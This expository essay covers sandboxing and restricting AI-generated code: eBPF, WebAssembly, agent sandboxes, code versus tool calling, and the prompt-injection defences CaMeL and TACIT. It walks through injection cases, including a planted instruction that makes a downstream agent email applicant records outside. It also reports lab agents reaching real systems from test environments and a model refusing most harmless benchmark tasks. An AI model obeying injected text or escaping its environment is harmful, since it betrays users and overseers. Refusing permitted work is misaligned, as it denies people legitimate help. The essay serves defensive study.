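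The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full access to the machine. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, for example to filter network traffic. These programs use an instruction set called eBPF, and a verifier has to approve each one first.

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two steps. The verifier first checks the program's layout and rejects loops and unreachable instructions. It then simulates every path through the program, tracking what each register might contain. Later versions of Linux accept loops that the verifier can show will end.

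If a program uses a byte from a network packet as a position in a 200-entry table, the verifier rejects the program because the byte could be anything from 0 to 255. If the program first tests whether the byte is below 200, the verifier narrows the range to 0–199 on the path where the test passes and allows the table read there. The verifier also distinguishes numbers from memory addresses. For example, it treats the sum of two addresses as a number, which the program can't use to access memory.

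A program with 30 separate branches can have about a billion paths, so the verifier doesn't check every path in full. If it has approved the code after a certain instruction for values from 0 to 199, it doesn't check that code again for values from 0 to 50. If the verifier's comparison misses a difference that affects safety, it may skip an unsafe path.

eBPF programs affect the rest of the kernel mainly by calling functions that the kernel provides. Each type of program has its own list of permitted functions, so a program that filters packets may not be able to call what a monitoring program can. The verifier checks that the program calls them with valid arguments.

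The eBPF verifier has repeatedly accepted unsafe programs because it calculated a range wrongly or lost track of what a register held. In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) collected vulnerabilities from Linux fixes, automatic test reports and public databases. Most came instead from the part of the kernel that runs accepted programs, where common faults included using memory after its release and mishandling simultaneous access. Fewer came from the verifier and from the compiler that turns approved eBPF code into machine code. If that compiler makes a mistake, the processor runs code that the verifier never approved.

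*Heimdall* (2026), which describes a system for translating eBPF programs into Rust, lists nine kinds of bug in programs that the verifier accepts. In one, a monitoring program passes leftover data from kernel memory to ordinary users. In another, a program asks the kernel to fill an area of memory and then uses that area without checking whether the request succeeded. Many of these bugs are not faults in the verifier, which checks that programs use only memory they may access, but not whether the contents are correct or safe to disclose.

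The verifier also rejects some correct programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes one from Cilium, a networking project, that was rejected because the verifier mishandled an address. Developers already knew about the bug, but some versions of Linux lacked the fix. Such errors don't break containment, but they give people a reason to make the verifier more complex.

Under one proposal, the user supplies a mathematical proof that a rejected program is safe, and the kernel only has to check the proof. Checking a proof is normally much simpler than finding one, so this should add little to the code that must be trusted. But *Keel* (2026) reports 13 previously unknown bugs in a proof checker of this kind, some of which could let an attacker forge a proof and get an unsafe program accepted.

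Linux developers and distributors responded by limiting who may load eBPF programs. Since 2021, the kernel's default configuration has let only privileged users load the types that were once open to ordinary users, and distributions such as Ubuntu have adopted the same default. The reason given in the configuration notes is speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which way a branch will go and starts on the instructions there before it knows. It may therefore briefly run steps that the verifier had correctly ruled out, and the effect on timing can reveal secrets.

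With this default, the verifier mostly protects the kernel from administrators' mistakes. It still examines every program, but Linux no longer relies on it alone to contain programs from untrusted users. Machine-written programs would belong in the same category as those programs.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a small instruction set. Compilers translate programs written in languages such as C or Rust into WebAssembly modules. The instructions do arithmetic, use memory, branch, loop and call functions. None of them opens a file, contacts a server or makes a system call.

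A WebAssembly module can affect the outside only through imports, which are functions the host supplies. The module lists the imports it needs and can't start unless the host provides them. If the sales-report program were a WebAssembly module, the host could supply only "read the next record" and "add a line to the report".

The rest of the design prevents a module from getting round this arrangement:

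- Before a module runs, a validator checks that each instruction receives the right kind of value and that each jump leads to a permitted place.
- The module's memory is a single numbered range of bytes, and the runtime (the software that runs the module) stops any attempt to read or write outside it.
- The code is not in that memory, so the module can neither read nor change its own instructions.
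- When a program chooses a function while running, it gives the function's position in a table. The runtime checks that the position exists and that the function there has the expected form.

A module can still interpret code that it holds as data, but this gives it no new ways to affect anything outside itself. It can also generate a new module, but only the host can load the new module, which goes through the same validation.

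Most runtimes translate WebAssembly into machine code for speed, so the sandbox depends on the compiler being correct. In 2023, the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, disclosed that its compiler had calculated some memory addresses wrongly on x86 processors. A valid module could therefore reach memory outside its range, which WebAssembly's rules forbid. The developers corrected the compiler.

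In 2020, Daniel Lehmann, Johannes Kinder and Michael Pradel showed that a faulty C program can be easier to hijack as a WebAssembly module than as ordinary machine code, because the module lacks some of the usual protections for its own memory. An attacker who sends the module malicious input may be able to make it call its imports in ways its author never intended. This changes little for containment, because the operators already have to assume that a machine-written program might call any import with any arguments. The imports must therefore be harmless in every combination.

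### Small languages and large ones cut down later

It seems safer to build a small language than to remove operations from a large one. When designers start with nothing, they have to add each dangerous operation deliberately. When they start with all of Python, they have to find every route to a dangerous operation, and a new version of Python may add more. The record supports this, but with two awkward cases:

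| System | Starting point | Main method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's restricted mode | Full Python | Replaced dangerous functions | Developers disabled it in 2003 |
| pysandbox | Full Python | Blocked routes to dangerous objects | Stinner abandoned it in 2013 |
| Java's Security Manager | Full Java | Checked permissions throughout the libraries | OpenJDK disabled it in 2025 |
| Native Client | Full x86 machine code | Verified a few rules about instructions and jumps | Early faults, then a good record; WebAssembly replaced it |
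| eBPF | A small instruction set | Tracks possible values on every path | Still in use, by default only for privileged users |
| WebAssembly | A small instruction set | Has no outside operations except imports | Still in use, with occasional faults in runtimes |

Native Client started with one of the largest instruction sets in common use and held up comparatively well. Its verifier accepted only instructions it recognised, and it could check most rules from an instruction and its immediate neighbours. It didn't have to analyse what the program was calculating.

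eBPF has far fewer instructions, but its verifier must work out which numbers a program could produce, and its programs share the kernel's memory and many of its functions. The verifier has grown to around 20,000 lines of C. A short list of operations therefore doesn't guarantee a small trusted part. What matters more is how much the enforcing software has to understand about each program, and how much other code the permitted operations can reach.

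The comparison is rough because attackers had more reason to study Java applets and the Linux kernel than pysandbox, and nobody knows how many faults remain undiscovered in any of these systems. But the Python projects' own developers judged them failures, which is better evidence than a count of reported bugs.

### Layers around generated code

Developers who run code from language models usually assume that any single barrier may fail. An early example is OpenAI's Codex, a 2021 model that wrote Python functions. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) explains that OpenAI had to run Codex's programs to test them, and that incorrect or malicious programs might damage the host or steal data.

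An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so a fault in that kernel can let a program escape. OpenAI therefore used gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host. When a program tries to open a file, gVisor handles the request and makes only a limited set of system calls to the real kernel. OpenAI also added firewall rules, written in eBPF, that blocked all network connections except those needed to control the experiment. These rules were part of the sandbox and were not written by the generated programs.

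Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method in *Thyme*, which trains a model to write Python that crops, rotates and measures images. Their sandbox scans each program for dangerous operations such as "remove", "unlink", "move" and "rename". It refuses to run a program that contains one, and stops any other program that runs longer than ten seconds. The scan catches only the operations the researchers thought to forbid. That may be enough to catch accidents by a model that only edits images, but it would be a weak defence against code designed to avoid the listed words.

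Coding agents need more access because they install software, run tests and edit whole projects. Many people no longer read what the agents write. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) defines vibe coding as relying on generated code and judging it by its results, without inspecting it line by line. A developer who works this way is unlikely to notice a dangerous command before it runs.

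In October 2025, Anthropic described a sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code. Commands can change files only in approved folders, and network traffic has to pass through a program outside the sandbox that allows connections only to approved sites. Anthropic argued that neither restriction works without the other, because the agent could send out any private file it can read if the network were open, and could change the settings that restrict its network access if it had free access to files.

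OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, which is newer than the 2021 model of the same name, takes a similar approach. In its usual mode for editing code, commands can write only to the project's folder and have no network access. The operating system enforces these limits, on Linux partly through a list of system calls. Both tools can run a command outside the sandbox if the user approves it, which leaves the user's judgement as the only barrier.

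Some commercial services run each agent in a small virtual machine, which has its own kernel, rather than in a container. A program that takes control of that kernel still has to get through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host.

Layers help most when they don't share a weakness. If the host's kernel enforces both the container and the firewall, a program that takes over the kernel can disable both. A firewall on a separate machine would still work. Running the smolagents interpreter inside a container also protects against a fault in Python better than using either alone, but if the operator makes a password for the company's database available inside both, neither will stop the program from using it.

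A sandbox can fail because of its settings even if its code has no faults. In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reached real systems from test environments, some of which were misconfigured. Operators can catch some such mistakes by first running a harmless program that tries to open a file outside its folder and contact a server the operators control. If either attempt succeeds, the restrictions in force are not the ones the operators intended. Even if both fail, the sandbox may still have a fault that the test did not trigger.

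## What restriction costs, and why the list of operations grows

A list of permitted operations that rules out harmful programs usually rules out some useful ones too. A language's expressiveness is the share of wanted tasks it lets a system do, which is different from computing power. A program that can only output text may be able to work out the best time for a meeting, but it can't add the meeting to anyone's calendar.

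Take the company whose system writes small programs to summarise sales records, and suppose its staff want 20 different jobs done:

| Operations on the list | Jobs it allows | Expressiveness | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original list | 11 | 55% | None |
| The same, plus "look up a supplier's price" | 15 | 75% | Confidential prices can appear in the report |
| The same, plus "send an email" | 19 | 95% | Confidential prices can leave the company |

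Each addition has an obvious benefit, since the person asking for it can name the jobs it would make possible. The risk is harder to see, because a new operation can combine with every existing one. A list of 5 operations has 20 ordered pairs of different operations, and a list of 42 has 1,722. Even AI Programmer's list grew beyond its original eight instructions, partly to speed up the search.

Nobody can list every task people will want, so researchers use benchmarks. The share of a benchmark that an agent completes is only a lower limit on the language's expressiveness, because a task may be possible in the language but too hard for the model.

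### Choosing tools or writing code

Most language-model agents choose from a list of tools, such as "search the calendar", and fill in the details in a fixed format called JSON. Agents now get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for other software to offer them. Anthropic gives the example of an agent connected to Slack, GitHub, company databases and dozens of MCP servers. Tool descriptions and results can take up more than 50,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, before the agent reads a request.

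Alternatively, the model can write a program that calls the tools as functions. To find overdue invoices among 30 customers, a tool-calling agent requests 30 records, and the model has to read them all. A program can fetch the records in a loop and return only the overdue invoices.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. Each model could act through Python (the CodeAct approach), JSON or plain text in a set format, with at most ten turns per task. Python had the highest success rate, or tied for it, for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, also needed about two fewer turns with Python than with text.

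*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared code with JSON in 14 newer models. Code did at least as well in 11. The other three, all older GPT models, scored about 20 to 27 points lower with code because they wrote line breaks incorrectly, so longer programs failed to run. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three models with public weights on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. Code used 70–90% fewer tokens.

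| Comparison | Model | Success with tool calls | Success with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4 (`gpt-4-1106-preview`) | 52.4% (JSON), 53.7% (text) | 74.4% |
| Patel and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| Patel and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Patel and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Rai | Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% |
| Rai | Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% |
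| Rai | Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% |

Gemma's gain is too small to rule out chance. It also depended on Rai's function descriptions including what each function returned. Without this information, Gemma's success with code fell to 66.4% and Nemotron's to 16.0%. A tool-calling agent can look at one result before choosing the next step, but a program has to handle results that the model has not yet seen.

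Code can also do things that no tool offers. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compares agents that control robots using GPT-6 Astra. The code-writing agent completed 96 task instances that the tool-calling agent did not, and the reverse happened in 36. In some of the 96, the code-writing agent used the camera's three-dimensional data to calculate something that none of the tools returned. About a quarter of the 96 may be due to luck, because in those the code only called a ready-made control policy that happened to succeed on that attempt.

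Loops and calculations add no authority if a script can call only the functions that were already available as tools. But scripts often have access to more than those functions. Wang and colleagues let scripts import existing Python packages, and one agent used these to download data and train a model. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that code saved tokens and time but gave attackers more opportunities, because text from a tool, including its error messages, can influence the next program the model writes.

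*Every Software as an Agent* (Xu, 2025) goes further and runs model-written code inside a desktop application. Five models each completed six to eight of ten tasks in a music player and a text editor. Xu rates this approach above fixed functions and screen control for the range of tasks it allows, but lowest for safety, because the code can reach nearly anything in the application's memory or on disk.

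The length of the list is therefore misleading here too. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) limited coding agents to a single tool that runs code. Their pass rates stayed about the same because that tool can do what the others do.

Removing a powerful operation also sometimes does little harm. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), coding agents tried to repair faulty programs with and without permission to run code. Without permission, Claude Code's success rate fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points, and it used 56–62% fewer tokens. Operators can run this kind of test before deciding that an operation is indispensable.

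### CaMeL

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which is designed to stop such instructions from controlling the agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes how CaMeL's two models and interpreter divide the work.

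Suppose a user asks, "Email Julie a summary of Monday's meeting. Her address is in the notes." The planning model reads this request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a short Python program, shown here in simplified form:

| Line of the program | What happens |
|---|---|
| `notes = read_file("monday.txt")` | The interpreter stores the notes and records where they came from and who may read them |
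| `address = ask("Find Julie's address", notes)` | A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns an address, and the interpreter records that the address came from the notes |
| `summary = ask("Summarise this", notes)` | The second model writes a summary, and the interpreter records that it also came from the notes |
| `send_email(address, summary)` | The interpreter checks whether the person at this address may read the notes, and sends the email only if so |

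Suppose an attacker has added "send all files to this address" to the notes. This may cause the second model to put something strange in the summary, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no line that sends other files. If the attacker has instead replaced Julie's address, the program will try to email the wrong person. The interpreter blocks the email because that person isn't allowed to read the notes, but only if the operators have written a policy that requires this check.

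CaMeL guarantees that text returned by tools can't add a tool call to the plan. The agent might have 40 tools, but this program can use only the two that the request needs, `read_file` and `send_email`. In effect, CaMeL creates a new permitted list for each request, which is one way to keep the list short as the agent gains tools.

Even with this guarantee, untrusted text can influence which branch runs if the plan has two. An attacker can also make the summary false, which matters if Julie acts on it. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that a program can still leak information through side channels such as timing.

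CaMeL also excludes some useful tasks. If the user says "do whatever Emma's email asks", the planning model can't write the steps in advance, because it isn't allowed to read the email. CaMeL's programs are also limited to a subset of Python in which they can't define their own functions, according to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, Slack and travel. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The drop was larger in a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, in which a coordinating agent delegated industrial tasks to four specialised agents. Giving every agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for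 the two strongest. The researchers had already added full descriptions of what each tool returns, so missing documentation does not explain the drop.

### Extending the guarantee

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents give each other instructions. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the applicants' records, which contain a planted instruction to email the records to an outside address. The coordinating agent's program puts the summary into its message to a notification agent. That agent's planning model treats the message as its user's request and adds the email to its plan.

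Premise 4 fails here because the first agent's output gained new powers when another agent read it. The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner can refer to the data only by name.

In 949 attacked tasks per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model tested in a large study.

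Odersky and colleagues take a different approach in TACIT, which runs agents' code in the programming language Scala. It uses object capabilities, which are references that let code use files, network connections and the like. The compiler tracks which of these references each piece of code can use and rejects unsafe code before it runs.

For example, TACIT puts a secret password in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent may apply a function to the password only if that function has no access to files, the network or any other outside effect. The compiler accepts a function that measures the password's length, and the result stays in a wrapper too. It rejects a function that writes the password to a file. If the agent prints the wrapper, the user sees the password on a separate channel, while the agent's model receives only asterisks.

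Odersky and colleagues tested this with two models, each in 131 trials that included injected instructions and direct requests for secrets. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

The restriction did little to reduce performance on ordinary tasks. On simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with TACIT than with normal tool calls, perhaps because the compiler's error messages helped them correct their code. On a set of software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. TACIT limits what a program has the authority to do, but it restricts calculation much less because programs can still define functions and use recursion.

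The comparison with CaMeL on AgentDojo is less favourable:

| Domain | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | 52.8% | 56.9% |
| Office work | 81.4% | 52.9% | 53.8% | 50.5% |
| Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | 1.4% | 64.3% |

Each system had one successful attack in 1,926 trials. Odersky and colleagues call the task results comparable, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT's completion rate on office tasks was 28.5 percentage points lower. CaMeL completed 1.4% of travel tasks, compared with 74.3% with the other model, so how much a restriction reduces task completion can depend heavily on the model.

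TACIT's trusted part includes the Scala compiler, the library that provides the capabilities and the software that runs the code. Its guarantee doesn't cover timing or what an external program does after the agent starts it.

### A general language inside a sandbox

Claude Code can write programs in any language and run ordinary commands, so no short list could cover its operations. By default, it asks the user before it changes a file or runs most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warns that people who constantly have to click "approve" may stop paying attention to what they approve.

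When the sandbox is on, commands run without a prompt as long as they use only approved folders and sites. The operating system enforces these limits on every program a command starts, whatever language it is written in. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm it prevented.

The web version of Claude Code keeps the passwords for the user's code repository outside the sandbox. A separate program receives the agent's requests to the repository, checks them (for example, that the agent is changing only the permitted branch), and then adds the password. The agent can use a general-purpose programming language inside the sandbox, but it has only a few narrow operations for changing the repository.

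Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with any network access can still leak data it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still damage it. Odersky and colleagues make a similar criticism of sandboxes in general. An agent may have permission to read a private file and permission to contact a language model on another company's computers. It can then leak the file by sending it to that model, without exceeding either permission.

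### When the lost tasks are worth it

Supporters of narrow languages can point out that one leak may cost far more than a completed task saves. Suppose a narrow system completes 770 of a company's 1,000 daily tasks and a general one completes 840. If each extra task saves £5 of staff time, the general system saves another £350 a day. One additional £100,000 leak every 286 days would cancel out that saving. Relying on the model's own caution can also lose tasks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, even though these runs contained no attack.

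A narrow language is the better choice when the tasks are similar and known in advance, as they are for FlashFill, and when mistakes do serious harm or can't be undone. It also suits systems that read text from strangers or run thousands of programs without supervision. The people running the system must be able to show that the language's operations are harmless in every combination. Otherwise, the restriction will rule out some tasks without containing the code.

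The case for a general language is that developers can't predict what a software project will need. A coding agent may have to install a package, start a test server and write a small program to find a bug. If each step needs a new entry on the list of allowed operations, the list will soon allow almost everything, and the developers will have spent their time maintaining it. An outer sandbox avoids this because its limits don't depend on which operations the code uses.

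This works best when the sandbox contains no secrets, has no network access or can reach only sites that can't pass data on, and the operators can discard all changes. A copy of a public software project on a temporary machine meets these conditions. An agent that reads private email and can also send messages does not, because the access it needs for its work is enough to cause a leak. For that agent, a system like CaMeL or TACIT is more useful, inside a sandbox that limits the damage if its interpreter or compiler has a fault.

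Operators can also give each job its own list of operations instead of keeping one long list for all of them. In the sales example, only four of the 20 jobs need "send an email". If the other 16 run without it, a faulty program in one of them can't email a supplier's prices to anyone. It could still leak them if a program that can send email sends whatever the other programs put in a shared folder.
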